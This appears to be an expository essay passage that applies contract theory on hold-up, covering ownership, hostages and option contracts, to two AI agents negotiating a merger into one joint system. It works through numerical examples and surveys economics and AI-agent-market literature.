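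*Investing in a Relationship* finds that a principal who invests before a repeated relationship with an agent may invest more when both can observe the returns, because the investment also strengthens the agent's reasons to keep informal promises. This mechanism depends on the parties expecting to deal with each other again. It would therefore do little for two agents that plan to merge once and then shut down, although it could help them during a long period of joint work before the merger.

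### Sharing revenue from one AI system

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) comes closer to the case of two agents building one system. A general developer trains a model to some level of performance, a specialist improves it for a particular market, and they share the revenue, which depends on the final performance. In one illustration, the developer brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25. They have agreed to split the revenue 80/20, so the developer receives 20 and the specialist 5.

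Hold-up cannot arise in Laufer and colleagues' analysis because the developer and the specialist agree on the split before either invests, and neither can reopen it. They mention hold-up only as a related field in which parties can renegotiate. Their results therefore describe what two AI developers could achieve if they had already solved the hold-up problem.

In that setting, even a party that could dictate the terms may want to share the revenue. If the developer's cost coefficient is twice the specialist's and costs rise with the square of the improvement, the developer does best by leaving the specialist a third of the revenue, because the specialist then does more work. This motive disappears once the other party's work is done, so a specialist has no reason to leave revenue to a developer that has already finished its model.

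To illustrate the loss with their formulas, suppose each side's cost is the square of the performance it adds. With a binding 80 per cent share of the revenue, the developer brings performance to 0.4. If it expects the specialist to force an even split later, it stops at 0.25. The efficient level is 0.5, so the developer underinvests even with a binding agreement, because each party pays all of its own costs but receives only part of the revenue. With these equal costs, an even split is the best fixed share, and it yields a net gain of 0.375 out of a possible 0.5.

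When a general developer merges with a specialist, the specialist may be more exposed to hold-up, even if it has spent far less. Its improvements may be worth little without access to the model they were made for. If there are several specialists, the developer's general model is not very specific to any of them, because the developer can lose one and still earn revenue from the others.

### Would rational agents bargain on predicted positions?

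Some people who discuss AI mergers argue that rational agents would never need to get into such positions. If both can predict how an arms race would go, they can skip it and agree on the terms it would have produced. An agent with a weapon that could destroy half of what its rival values would get better terms without using it, and perhaps without building it. By the same reasoning, A and B could predict how each investment would change their outside options and agree on the division before investing, so sunk investments would not affect the bargaining.

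This is a good argument about arms races, where the spending serves only to improve an agent's position and both sides gain by avoiding it. But the joint system needs A's component, so somebody has to spend the 25.

For such spending, the argument works only if the early bargain is binding. Otherwise, better forecasts only make A more certain that it should stay out, because it expects a share of 60 after a second round of talks, or 50 if B can keep its data.

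B might bind itself by being the kind of agent that keeps to any terms it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Such an agent would accept the agreed 47.5 after A had invested, because only agents that do so get offered the deal. Before spending the 25, A would have to verify that B has this disposition and cannot drop it afterwards.

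## Vertical integration: giving one agent control of the joint system

Economists' first answer to hold-up was common ownership. A newspaper that owns its press doesn't have to bargain with a press owner, so nobody can reopen the price once the press is installed. Economists call it vertical integration when a firm buys its supplier or customer, as General Motors did with the car-body maker Fisher Body. Agents A and B could do something similar by giving one of them control of the joint system while they are still building it.

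### Authority or control rights

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because constantly making new contracts is expensive. An employee instead signs one long-term contract agreeing to follow the employer's commands. Williamson's account of integration builds on this idea. Two separate firms that depend on each other have to haggle whenever circumstances change, whereas a manager in charge of both can settle the matter with an order.

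Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, objected that this explains why contracts between firms are costly but not why ownership would help. They argued that a supplier who looked after his own interests as an owner will presumably do the same as an employee, whereas earlier writers seemed to accept that integration "transforms a hostile supplier into a docile employee". They added that buying a supplier doesn't automatically reveal anything new about it, since a firm can arrange to audit a supplier it doesn't own.

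Suppose a buyer takes over its supplier, keeps the old owner as manager, goes on paying the old contract price and lets the manager keep the profits. The only change is that the buyer can now step in when that would help. Integration could then never do harm, and it would be hard to explain why firms ever stop growing.

Grossman and Hart define ownership as residual control rights, which are the rights to make decisions that the contract leaves open. If a contract covers one print run and the publisher then wants another, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. A buyer that acquires these rights cannot promise to use them only when it should, because nobody could specify those decisions beforehand. The old owner loses them and so has less reason to invest. One firm should therefore buy another only if its own management gains more from control than the other firm's management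 loses.

Williamson attributes the loss to wasteful haggling after the investment. In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties always reach an efficient deal at that stage, and the loss comes from investments they didn't make earlier. The worked example fits Grossman and Hart's model, since A and B together end up with 95 whenever A invests. If AI agents can bargain quickly and with little waste, that model probably fits them better too.

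### The chef, the skipper and the tycoon

In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) treat ownership of an asset as only the power to exclude others from it. They illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. The yacht also needs a skipper, who is easy to replace.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs the consent of both the skipper and the tycoon. Splitting the 240 three ways gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover his costs, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's consent and gets 120, which does cover his costs. The same is true if the chef owns the yacht.

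Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 to add another 240, perhaps by studying the history of the local islands. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper would get only a third of that 240 and so won't invest. Both invest only if the tycoon owns it, even though the tycoon invests nothing. Hart and Moore prove that an agent should own any asset that is useless to the others without that agent, and that if only one agent invests, that agent should own all the assets.

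### What control does for A

Only A invests in the original example, so Hart and Moore's rule would make A the controller. Suppose that A, once it has built its component, could run the joint system without B and get 60. If A had not built the component, it could still get only 40. After investing, A's share is

60 + (120 − 100)/2 = 70.

A nets 45, more than the 40 it would get alone, so it invests. B gets 50, so it also gains by giving A control.

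Control helps because it makes the component worth something to A even if talks fail. By the return rule for sunk investments, A receives half of any increase in its outside option, so its return on the component rises from 20 to 30. It needs a return of 25, so it must be able to run the system alone for at least 50.

If A couldn't run the system at all without B, giving A control would not help. Hart and Moore find that when every agent is indispensable to every asset, it doesn't matter who controls what. Two agents would be in that position if both had to keep working on the joint system until it was finished.

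### When B has to invest too

Suppose B can also invest by spending 15 to adapt its data to the joint system, which adds another 40 to the joint value. If the merger fails, whichever agent controls the system can keep half of what each investment added. The controller's return on its own investment is 20 + 10 = 30. The other agent's return is 20 − 10 = 10, because half of the value it adds would improve the controller's outside option. If neither agent can use the system without the other's consent, each has a return of 20.

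A's component still costs 25, so A invests only if it has control. B invests unless A has control.

| Who controls the joint system | Who invests | A, net | B, net | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither without the other | B | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| A | A | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| B | B | 50 | 55 | 105 |

Giving A control secures A's component but loses B's data, which would have added just as much at a lower cost. Even A does worse with control than without it. If both invested, the total would be 120, but none of the three arrangements achieves that. Hart and Moore find a similar shortfall in their model. The parties tend to invest too little however they divide control, because each has to share part of its return.

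A's control would do no harm if B's investment cost less than 10, because B would still make it. The case for giving one agent control is therefore strongest when the other agent has little left to contribute, or when the controller could not use that contribution without the other agent.

### Complementary assets and joint ownership

Hart and Moore also ask which assets should have the same owner. Suppose the yacht consists of a galley and a hull, each useless without the other. Suppose also that other customers would now pay for the chef's and the skipper's work, and that the tycoon can now invest too. If the chef owns the galley and the skipper owns the hull, each needs the other's consent and keeps 120 of the 240 that his own investment adds. The tycoon needs the consent of both and keeps 80 of the 240 that his adds.

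If the chef owns both parts, he keeps his whole 240. The skipper still keeps 120, and the tycoon's return rises to 120 because he has one fewer person to bargain with. Hart and Moore conclude that strictly complementary assets, which are unproductive unless used together, should be under common control. If A held a trained network and B held the only hardware that could run it, this would be a reason to give one agent control of both.

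The same reasoning leads Hart and Moore to reject joint ownership, in which each of two owners can veto any use of an asset. A second veto gives an investor one more party to pay off. However, they assume that people invest in their own skills, which they take with them when they leave. In a footnote, they accept that joint ownership may be better when two parties build a physical asset together, because a sole owner would keep all the proceeds and the other party would have no reason to work on it.

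A joint system is more like the asset in that footnote than like the yacht. If A's component cost 15, as B's data does, both agents would invest under joint ownership, for a total of 160 − 30 = 130. If one agent had control, only that agent would invest and the total would be 105.

The parties could also toss a coin for ownership after both have invested. Hart and Moore consider two parties who both need an asset but can replace each other. A sole owner keeps the full return on its investment and the other party keeps half of its own, so with a coin toss each expects to keep three quarters. If they bring in an outsider and decide by majority vote, each keeps only two thirds, because the outsider takes a share. This counts against giving a neutral data-centre operator the deciding vote over a joint system, at least if the operator would use its vote to bargain for itself.

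### Joint ownership in longer relationships

Joint ownership looks better when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. The economist Maija Halonen showed in 2002 that the worst ownership arrangement for a single deal can work well in a long relationship, because the threat of falling back on it deters cheating.

Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They assume that partners who fall out separate, and that neither can use a jointly owned asset until they agree who gets it. In their example, one partner chooses how much to invest, and the efficient choice yields a surplus of 17. In a single deal, he invests nothing under joint ownership, which yields 14, and a moderate amount as sole owner, which yields 16. If they deal repeatedly, sufficiently patient partners can reach 17 under either arrangement. Joint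 ownership then gives them a stronger reason to cooperate, because if they broke up they would also have to haggle over the asset.

Blonski and Herbold then let the partner spend effort on raising the asset's value to outsiders, which doesn't benefit the partnership. Halonen's reasoning would favour sole ownership in this case, but Blonski and Herbold's still favours joint ownership. In *Theory of firm scope*, Hart and Holmstrom (2002) point to other models in which taking assets away from a party discourages this kind of effort and improves the party's investment in the relationship.

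Two agents that merge only once have no later deals to protect, but they may negotiate for a long time while they invest. Che and Sákovics (2019), in *To trade, or not to trade, that is the question*, study a single deal in which investment can continue until the parties agree or the talks fail. They find that joint ownership of complementary assets can be best, because it reduces what the parties get if they never agree.

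To apply their formulas to A and B, suppose the agents put enough of their resources under joint control that each would have only 30 if the talks collapsed. A still gets 60 after investing, or 35 net, which is now more than the 30 it would have without a deal. A also gains less by delaying. If B expects A to invest in the next round, B will offer A less in this one, since an immediate deal would save A the 25. A can then be expected to invest at once if the talks have at least a 40 per cent chance of continuing after each failed round.

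A would refuse to sign such an agreement unless B paid it a little over 5, because A could keep 40 by staying out. Unlike an advance payment in the original example, this payment does not spoil A's incentive to invest, because A gives up its 40 when it signs.

Joint ownership can also stop one partner from leaving for another. In *A Theory of the Firm based on Partner Displacement*, Hellmann and Thiele (2012) consider partners who cannot afford to pay each other to stay or to go. If each owns its own assets, one may leave for a new partner even though it gains less than the other loses. Joint ownership can prevent this, but it can also prevent a partner from leaving when that would be better overall. The more specific the assets are to the partnership, the stronger the case for joint ownership. For A and B, the choice would depend partly on how likely a better partner was to appear before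 they finished.

### The merger is itself the integration

Models of ownership usually assume that control is secure once it has been allocated. Hart and Moore assume that the parties can enforce any allocation they agree on, and Blonski and Herbold assume that a court can verify who owns what. A publisher, for example, can buy a press and then adapt it, because the law will stop the seller from using it after the sale.

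Two merging agents don't have this protection at the start because they are not yet under common control. Once the joint system has all their resources and runs on the agreed terms, neither agent can hold up the other. A completed merger might also escape Grossman and Hart's objection about docile employees, since the two original agents shut down and leave no manager with separate interests. But A has to build its component before the merger is complete, so the merger cannot protect that investment.

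Transferring title is also a legal act, and rival agents may have no court that both accept. Without one, control would depend on who can operate the machines. If the joint system runs on B's hardware, B can switch it off even if the agreement makes A the owner. It is even harder for A to stop B from using data that B has already copied. If human companies own the two agents and fall under the same legal system, ordinary property law could enforce much of the owner's control, at least over the hardware.

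### Giving A control early

The agents could respond by transferring control in stages. B could give A control of the unfinished system before A invests anything, while the system is still worth little, and keep the rest of its resources until the end. This would follow Hart and Moore's advice to give control to the agent whose investment matters most.

The payment B would demand in return depends on how much A could get by running the system alone. If A could get 65, equal bargaining would give A 72.5 and B 47.5, the terms they first agreed on. If A could get 80, bargaining would give A 80 and B only 40, so B would want 7.5 in advance to make up the difference. If A could get only 60, B would get 50 and could pay A 2.5 and still have the original 47.5. In each case the agents would settle the payment before A invested, so neither could use the investment to renegotiate it.

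B would also need to limit A's control. These figures assume that B can still leave with its 40. If B transferred all its resources while A was still in control, B would have nothing to fall back on, and A could claim almost all the system's value. A's control would therefore have to end before B's final transfer. B could also forbid specific acts, such as changing the shares written into the system, but A would keep every power that B had not thought to exclude.

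Even with Wei Dai's secure joint construction, B could refuse the final transfer and ask for better terms. But A could now run the unfinished system alone for 60, so B would have less to gain by refusing.

### Control of AI agents in user accounts

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply residual control to AI agents in a different setting. A user authorises an agent to shop, book or send messages through the user's account on an online platform. Zhang and Xu ask whether the platform may refuse access simply because a machine is operating the account. Before they bargain, the user, the agent's provider and the platform all make investments specific to this arrangement, as when the provider adapts its agent to the platform. They then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join.

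Zhang and Xu compare three regimes. Under Platform Control, the platform can block the agent, so the user and the provider get nothing from automation unless the platform agrees. This hold-up problem leads both to invest less. Under User Control, the user and the provider can get some value without the platform's cooperation, which increases their return on investing, but the provider has too little reason to prevent security and privacy harms to others. Under Certified Delegation, the agent has protected access if it meets a verifiable safety standard, and the platform can refuse it otherwise.

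In Zhang and Xu's main simulation, welfare is 19.5 per cent below the best possible level under Platform Control, 17.5 per cent below it under User Control and 9.5 per cent below it under Certified Delegation. They chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. They report that Certified Delegation did best in 13 of 14 variations of the model, but the paper still contains a note that the list of variations should be checked against the simulation code.

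In this simulation, moving control from the platform to the user raises the provider's investment only from 1.01 to 1.08, while the efficient level is 1.89. Certification raises it to 1.96, mainly because the standard requires that much. Most of the improvement therefore comes from verifying a minimum investment, which the usual models of hold-up assume is impossible. Zhang and Xu add that the provider might need a subsidy or other inducement to meet the standard.

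A and B could adopt a similar rule by giving A control only after its component passed an agreed test. B would not risk handing control to an agent that had contributed nothing. But A would have no protection until the test was complete, and the rule would work only if B could not block the transfer of control afterwards. If A and B could arrange all this, they could instead use the test to set A's final share, and might not need to give either agent control.

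## Hostages: putting something at risk to make the terms credible

Giving A control of the joint system protects A only if A could run it without B, but a hostage could protect A either way. B puts up something valuable and loses it if the merger fails, much as a company may agree to pay a termination fee if a takeover falls through. B then has more to lose from a breakdown, so it is in a weaker position to demand new terms.

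### A buyer who may cancel

The standard economic treatment is Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983), which he reworked in his 1985 book. In his model, a seller buys special equipment before the buyer knows what the product will be worth. The buyer then either takes delivery or cancels.

Suppose the equipment costs 15 and has no other use, and making the product costs another 20. The product is equally likely to turn out to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer. A seller that has to break even charges 50. The buyer accepts half the time, and each sale brings in 30 more than the cost of production, so the seller recovers its 15 on average. But the buyer cancels whenever the product is worth less than 50, even if it is worth 30 or 40 and would cost only 20 to make.

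If the buyer pays the seller 15 whenever it cancels, the price can fall to 35. The buyer then accepts whenever the product is worth more than 35 − 15 = 20, which is the efficient rule.

| Hostage | Price | Buyer accepts above | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 15, worthless to the seller | 40 | 25 | 13.1 |
| 15, worth 15 to the seller | 35 | 20 | 17 |

The seller breaks even in every row, so the buyer gets the whole benefit of the hostage and has a reason to offer one. Williamson warns against assuming that a seller who asks for a hostage is abusing its power, since the buyer gets a lower price in return.

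### Deterrence, compensation and screening

Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009) distinguishes three effects of a hostage: deterrence, compensation and screening. In its example, an employer pays to train a new employee. A contract requiring the employee to repay part of the cost if he leaves early deters him from leaving and compensates the employer if he does. If he instead buys a house near his job, the employer would receive nothing if he left, but he would still be deterred because moving again would be expensive. Buying a house also costs more for someone who expects an offer from elsewhere, so the employer can infer that an employee who buys one probably expects to stay.

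Legal and economic writers often describe the ideal hostage as dear to the giver and worthless to the taker, because the taker then has no reason to seize it on a pretext. Williamson recommends such a hostage only for screening, and his example is a king who must send one of two daughters he loves equally and should send the ugly one. If the giver may actually cancel, a hostage worthless to the taker leaves the taker to bear the loss and charge for it in advance. In the table, such a hostage raises the buyer's expected gain by only 0.6, compared with 4.5 for one that the seller values fully.

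### A hostage from B

In the example of agents A and B, suppose A has spent its 25 and B will lose a hostage worth *h* if the merger fails. B's outside option is now 40 − *h*, and equal bargaining gives A

40 + (120 − 80 + *h*)/2 = 60 + *h*/2.

A hostage of 25, equal to A's cost, therefore restores the agreed 72.5, while a hostage of 10 is enough to make A willing to invest. If the hostage passes to A at full value, A's outside option also rises by *h* and its share becomes 60 + *h*, so a hostage of 12.5 restores the agreed terms. The smaller hostage matters to B because 25 is more than 60 per cent of everything B has on its own.

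These figures assume that B loses the hostage only if A has built the component. If B lost it whether or not A had built the component, A could skip the work and still make the same threat. The joint system would be worth 80, and A would get 52.5 of it with either hostage, more than the 47.5 it nets by investing. If the hostage passes to A, A doesn't need to bargain. It can pretend to have built the component, let the merger fail and leave with 52.5. Williamson describes the same danger with sellers who claim to have bought special equipment and then contrive a breach to collect the buyer's bond.

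So somebody has to check A's component. The agents could also use a reliable test to set the shares directly, but they would then need an enforcer able to make B hand over its resources. With a hostage, they need only someone who can hold it, read the test result and see whether the merger went ahead.

The agents could instead agree that B loses the hostage as soon as it asks for new terms. B gains 12.5 by reopening the terms, so by Raub's condition any hostage worth more than that would deter it. This rule would work even if outside options served only as minimums in the bargaining. In that case, a hostage that B loses only by leaving, and that A does not receive, would have no effect on the even split. However, the enforcer would have to distinguish an attempt at hold-up from a genuine complaint about A's component.

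### Losing a hostage through bad luck

A merger can also fail for technical reasons after A has invested. Raub finds that if the giver can lose a hostage through bad luck, the hostage should not be too valuable, or the giver will refuse to post it. He also finds that compensation matters more when bad luck is likely.

In the example, with a hostage of 25 that A does not receive, the deal is worthwhile for the agents only if the chance of such a failure is below about 23 per cent. With a hostage of 12.5 that A does receive, the limit rises to 37.5 per cent. Above that, the component isn't worth building anyway, because its expected contribution is less than 25. So when failure is a serious risk, a hostage that A can use is better than one it can't, provided A cannot fake its side of the bargain.

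### Hostages that stay with their owners

Williamson suggests that two firms can avoid the danger of a contrived breach if each makes specific investments to supply the other. His main example comes from Canada, where Imperial Oil supplied Shell in the Maritime provinces and received oil products from Shell in Montreal. Under an agreement like this, each firm builds a larger plant than it otherwise would. If the exchange ends, both have spare capacity that they can fill only at distress prices. Each firm keeps its own plant, so neither holds anything of the other's that it could seize.

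An exchange also gives each firm a reason to accept deliveries it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the firms trade at a price of 2, each unit costs 1 to make, and the resale price falls to just under 2. A firm that only buys would cancel, but one that also sells would take the delivery because it would lose its own margin of 1 if the exchange stopped.

Canadian competition investigators had interpreted the same agreements as collusion. They cited a Gulf Oil document in which a company had to pay its "ante" by investing in refining and distribution before others would deal with it. They also objected that Imperial renewed its agreement with Shell only after adding a price penalty that applied if Shell grew faster than normal. Williamson interprets the ante as evidence of commitment, and the penalty as a way to keep the two firms equally dependent on each other. He accepts that such limits on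 growth could also be used to divide the market. The documents he quotes fit either interpretation, so the case illustrates his mechanism but doesn't test it.

### When two investments secure each other

Suppose the work on the joint system can be split, so that A and B each sink 12.5 and the system reaches 120 only if both do. Each then gets 60 and nets 47.5. Both investing is an equilibrium, because an agent that held back while the other invested would get only 40. Neither investing is also an equilibrium, because an agent that invested alone would be left with 27.5. But if the investments are visible, A can safely go first, because B then does better by investing than by staying at 40.

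If each contribution adds 20 by itself, neither agent invests, because each would spend 12.5 and get back only 10, half of what it adds. If both invested, each would still net 47.5, as before.

Equal investments therefore protect each other only if each is worth much less without the other. With these costs, both agents can be expected to invest only if one contribution alone adds no more than 15, so that the second adds at least 25. The bargaining also has to be fairly even. If B could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at the end, A would net 27.5 even though B had invested as much as A.

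B could use this to help with A's component by paying a data centre directly for half of the processor time. If B gave A the money in advance instead, A could keep it without investing. If A cannot use the half B paid for on anything else, and the component needs both halves, A spends 12.5 and gets 60.

### What an AI agent could post

Several proposals for markets where AI agents trade with each other include something like a hostage, though they do not deal with mergers. *The Agent Economy* (2026) starts from the point that nobody can sue an AI agent, and so proposes smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold a payment until the agreed conditions are met. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests "compute bonds", under which an agent that violates a contract forfeits processor hours or credits for running models. It leaves the detailed design to future work.

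In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply a similar idea to states, asking how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips.

Patell and Guest point out that it is hard to decide when to return a hostage, because a state could wait until it had its resources back and then attack. This is easier for merging agents, since B's hostage can stay in place until B has handed over everything else. Patell and Guest also warn that a hostage that is large today could be trivial to a country that has acquired powerful AI. Similarly, if the joint system turned out to be worth 200 instead of 120, B's gain from reopening the terms would rise from 12.5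 to about 20.8, and a hostage of 15 would no longer deter B. A hostage that grows with the project's value would be safer than a fixed sum.

They also worry that a powerful state might take its resources back by force. The holder could destroy them at the first sign of an attack, but A would then receive no compensation.

The table compares what B might post.

| What B posts | Value to A | Proof that B has lost it | Could B keep a copy? |
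|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | High | Good if an independent party holds them | No |
| Future revenue | High | Weak if B can redirect its customers' payments | No |
| Hardware built only for B's designs | Low | Good if an independent party holds it | No |
| Data or a trained model useful only to B | Low | Poor | Yes |

Processors are a good hostage when bad luck is a serious risk to the merger, because A can use them as compensation. Hardware built only for B would be better if A might fake its investment or contrive a failure. Either kind of hostage has to be kept where B cannot reach it.

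Data and trained models are poor hostages because B may still have them after supposedly losing them. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* retells a medieval story that shows the difficulty with a replaceable hostage. John Marshal gave King Stephen his son as a hostage and then broke his word. When the king threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he could produce more sons.

Copying would matter less if the hostage were a damaging secret, because disclosure would harm B however many copies B kept. The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can confess to something shameful, which the kidnapper can threaten to reveal if the victim talks. But A could keep a copy of B's secret too, so B could never be sure of getting this hostage back if the merger failed through no fault of B's.

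B might also put its reputation at risk. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that reputation does less to discipline an agent that can easily create a new identity and quickly rebuild its standing. It supplements reputation with staking, in which an agent deposits assets that it can lose for misconduct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise makes persistent identity a condition for using reputation. An agent that intends to shut down after the merger has even less reason to care about its reputation, unless it expects to need other partners if the merger fails.

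### Renegotiating the forfeit

King Stephen did not kill the boy he held hostage. A reader of Williamson's article raises the corresponding game-theoretic objection that a hostage matters only if the taker would still benefit from carrying out the forfeit when the time comes. If A gains nothing by destroying B's hostage, B can offer A a little to spare it.

With equal bargaining power, this is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose B would lose a hostage of 25 if the merger failed, but the agents could still agree to release it. They would split the 25 that they saved, so failure would leave A with 52.5 and B with 27.5. A's share of the joint system would then be

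52.5 + (120 − 80)/2 = 72.5,

exactly as before.

Renegotiation does weaken a hostage that B loses for asking for new terms, if B loses it only when A reports the breach. B can pay A to stay silent, and with equal bargaining power the payment is half the hostage's value. B would then pay only 6.5 to keep a hostage worth 13, which is less than the 12.5 it gains from new terms, so it would reopen the terms. The hostage would have to be worth 25 to deter B. If B lost it automatically, just over 12.5 would be enough.

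The objection is strongest when B can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the hostage is worthless to A, B can then buy its release for almost nothing, which leaves A with 40 again. If the hostage would pass to A, B has to give A at least 40 + *h*, so a hostage worth 25 still makes A willing to invest.

AI agents might be able to make the forfeit automatic. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a program releases the money in escrow without anyone's approval once an agent proves that it has met the agreed goal, and refunds the money if the deadline passes first. Merging agents would have to change the refund rule so that B forfeits its hostage at the deadline, since B could otherwise get it back by waiting.

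A and B would also have to give up the power to change the program together, or they could still renegotiate the forfeit. Giving up that power would be risky if the test of A's component might be wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators for valuable commitments, so that a party can contest an agreement that someone has exploited. B would want that protection in case a faulty test cost it the hostage, but a cancellation period would also give B time to bargain with A over the forfeit.

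## Long-term contracts and the problem of renegotiation

With a hostage, B loses something if it abandons the agreed terms. A long-term contract addresses the same problem more directly by making the terms binding before A invests. Firms that depend on each other, such as coal suppliers and electric utilities, often sign contracts that run for many years.

If A's investment is observable but not verifiable, a contract can depend on whether the merger goes ahead and on what each agent receives, but not on whether A invested.

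### Three contracts for A and B

The simplest contract gives A 60.4 per cent of the joint system, the share the agents first agreed on, and obliges both to complete the merger whether or not A has invested. B can no longer demand better terms. But, as the original example showed, A then gets 48.3 if it doesn't invest and only 47.5 if it does. B would be left with 31.7 if A didn't invest, so B refuses to sign.

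A would have to receive at least 75 of the 120 (62.5 per cent) to invest, and no more than 80 (66.7 per cent) to leave B with 40 or more. An enforcer would also have to be able to make B hand over its resources.

An option contract can support the original terms. It lets B either complete the merger by giving A 72.5 or decline to merge. If A has invested, B gets 47.5 by completing and 40 by declining, so it completes. If A has not invested, B would keep only 80 − 72.5 = 7.5 by completing, so it declines and both agents stay at 40. A therefore does better by investing. Any amount between 65 and 80 would work. Nobody has to prove that A built the component, because B knows whether A did and chooses accordingly.

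Now suppose B can let the option lapse and then propose a merger anyway. If B does this after A has invested, the agents face the original hold-up problem, and equal bargaining gives them 60 each. B prefers 60 to 47.5, so it lets the option lapse. A would then net 35, so it does not invest.

| Contract | A's net payoff if it invests | A's net payoff if it does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of 60.4 per cent | 47.5 | 48.3 | B refuses to sign |
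| Option for B at 72.5, with no merger otherwise | 47.5 | 40 | A invests |
| Option for B at 72.5, with fresh bargaining if it lapses | 35 | 40 | A does not invest |

### What the theory says about renegotiation

The two options differ in whether the parties can replace their contract later. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) study parties who cannot describe future circumstances well enough for a court to verify which one has occurred. The parties can partly make up for this by including a procedure for revising the price. But Hart and Moore conclude that the parties' ability to rescind the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions they can arrange.

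Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, obtain a much better result by assuming that the court can tell whether the seller refused to deliver or the buyer refused to accept (University of Helsinki lecture notes, *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model*, 2005). The parties can then give the seller the right to decide on delivery, with one payment if it delivers and another if it does not. Nöldeke and Schmidt show that this simple option leads to efficient investment and trade.

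A fixed price helps because it lets the seller keep everything it saves by investing. In the earlier example, the seller could spend 25 to cut its production cost from 60 to 20. When the parties bargained after the investment, the price fell and the seller kept only 20 of the 40 it saved. If the seller has the right to deliver at a price of 80, the investment raises its profit on the sale from 20 to 60, so it keeps all 40.

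Edlin and Reichelstein showed in 1996 that even a contract for a fixed price and quantity can be enough to solve the hold-up problem. Their result assumes that the seller invests to lower its own costs and that the parties can then renegotiate freely, as summarised in *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* (Itoh and Morita, 2009). The contract protects the seller through the ordinary remedies for breach, because a court can order delivery or damages if renegotiation fails.

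Suppose an investment saves the seller 1 on every unit it makes. The parties will eventually want either 60 or 140 units, with equal probability, so the investment saves 100 on average. Without a contract, the seller keeps half of that, or 50. With a contract for 100 units, it keeps the full saving on those 100, plus half the saving on any units the parties add and minus half the saving on any they remove. It therefore gains either 120 or 80, for an average of 100, which equals the investment's full average saving.

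Che and Hausch found in 1999 that this result depends on who benefits from the investment. They called an investment cooperative if it benefits the other party, as when a seller improves a product for the buyer. If investments are cooperative enough and the parties cannot rule out renegotiation, a contract may do no better than no contract. If each party's investment benefits only the other, this is true however they divide bargaining power.

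The same example shows why. Suppose the seller's investment makes each unit worth 1 more to the buyer. Under a contract for 100 units at a fixed price, the buyer keeps all of that added value on those units. The seller gains half the added value on any units the parties add and loses half on any they remove. It therefore gains or loses 20, which averages to zero, whereas it would have received 50 without a contract.

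### Which case a merger resembles

If A receives a fixed amount, everything its component adds goes to B, and A is in the position of Che and Hausch's cooperative investor. If A receives a share of the joint system, it keeps that share of whatever the component adds, and nobody has to prove what the component is worth. Merging agents can use this kind of payment more easily than most buyers and sellers. A health-care provider, for example, can't easily pay for a logo with a share of the value the logo brings it.

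But the component makes A's share of the resources more valuable to A only if it helps the joint system pursue A's goals, not just B's. Most investments in a joint system would probably help both agents somewhat. They would still be closer to Che and Hausch's case than to a seller cutting its own costs, because much of the benefit would go to the other agent. An exception would be a way for A to do its own part of the work with fewer resources.

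### Which agent takes the last step

The option at 72.5 seems to contradict Che and Hausch, since it makes A invest even though B receives the whole increase in value. Buzard and Watson (2010) explain the discrepancy in *Contract, Renegotiation, and Hold Up*. In Che and Hausch's model, as in many others, the court carries out the trade after hearing from the parties, so a contract can in effect only force or forbid trade, depending on what they report. Buzard and Watson instead let one party decide whether to complete the trade, and that party can base its decision on facts it could not prove to the court.

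They find that efficient investment is possible if one party invests and the other completes the trade, but generally not if the same party does both. Watson and Wignall illustrate the second case with an advertising agency that designs an advertisement and also decides whether to put it up on its own billboard. If the client pays the agency for putting it up, the agency will put up a bad advertisement as readily as a good one. Similarly, if A had the right to force a merger at 72.5, it would do so without building anything. B should therefore hold the option, and the agents should arrange the handover so that B takes the last step.

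Watson and Wignall also consider an option that never expires, which doesn't make the problem worse in principle but can lead to two self-fulfilling outcomes. If both agents expect B to complete the merger at 72.5, A has no reason to accept less. If both expect B to wait until A gives way, A may give way at once. Watson and Wignall show that a contract whose price changes over time can eliminate the bad outcome.

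*Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments* (Evans, 2005) proposes a contract that encourages investment by using the fact that bargaining can end in several ways. After the time for investing has passed, one party names the terms of trade, and the other has a permanent option to accept them. The contract may also require a party to post a bond. The parties trade on the named terms if both have invested, but if one has not, they bargain in a way that leaves that party worse off. Each therefore has a reason to invest, even when the investment benefits the other party. If neither can post a bond, Evans recommends letting the party with the higher investment cost (A in the example) or the weaker bargaining position name the terms.

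However, Evans shows only that a good outcome exists. To reach it, A and B would have to expect it and keep expecting it after A had invested. B might announce that it intended to hold out, but if A did not believe this, B would do better to accept the terms. Agents that could read each other's plans might find it easier to settle on the good outcome, although either could still try to change those plans later.

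Che and Sákovics also reach a positive result for negotiations in which the parties can keep investing until they agree. In that setting, a contract can support purely cooperative investment by imposing very poor terms on both parties if the talks collapse. This works for the same reason that joint control helped A earlier.

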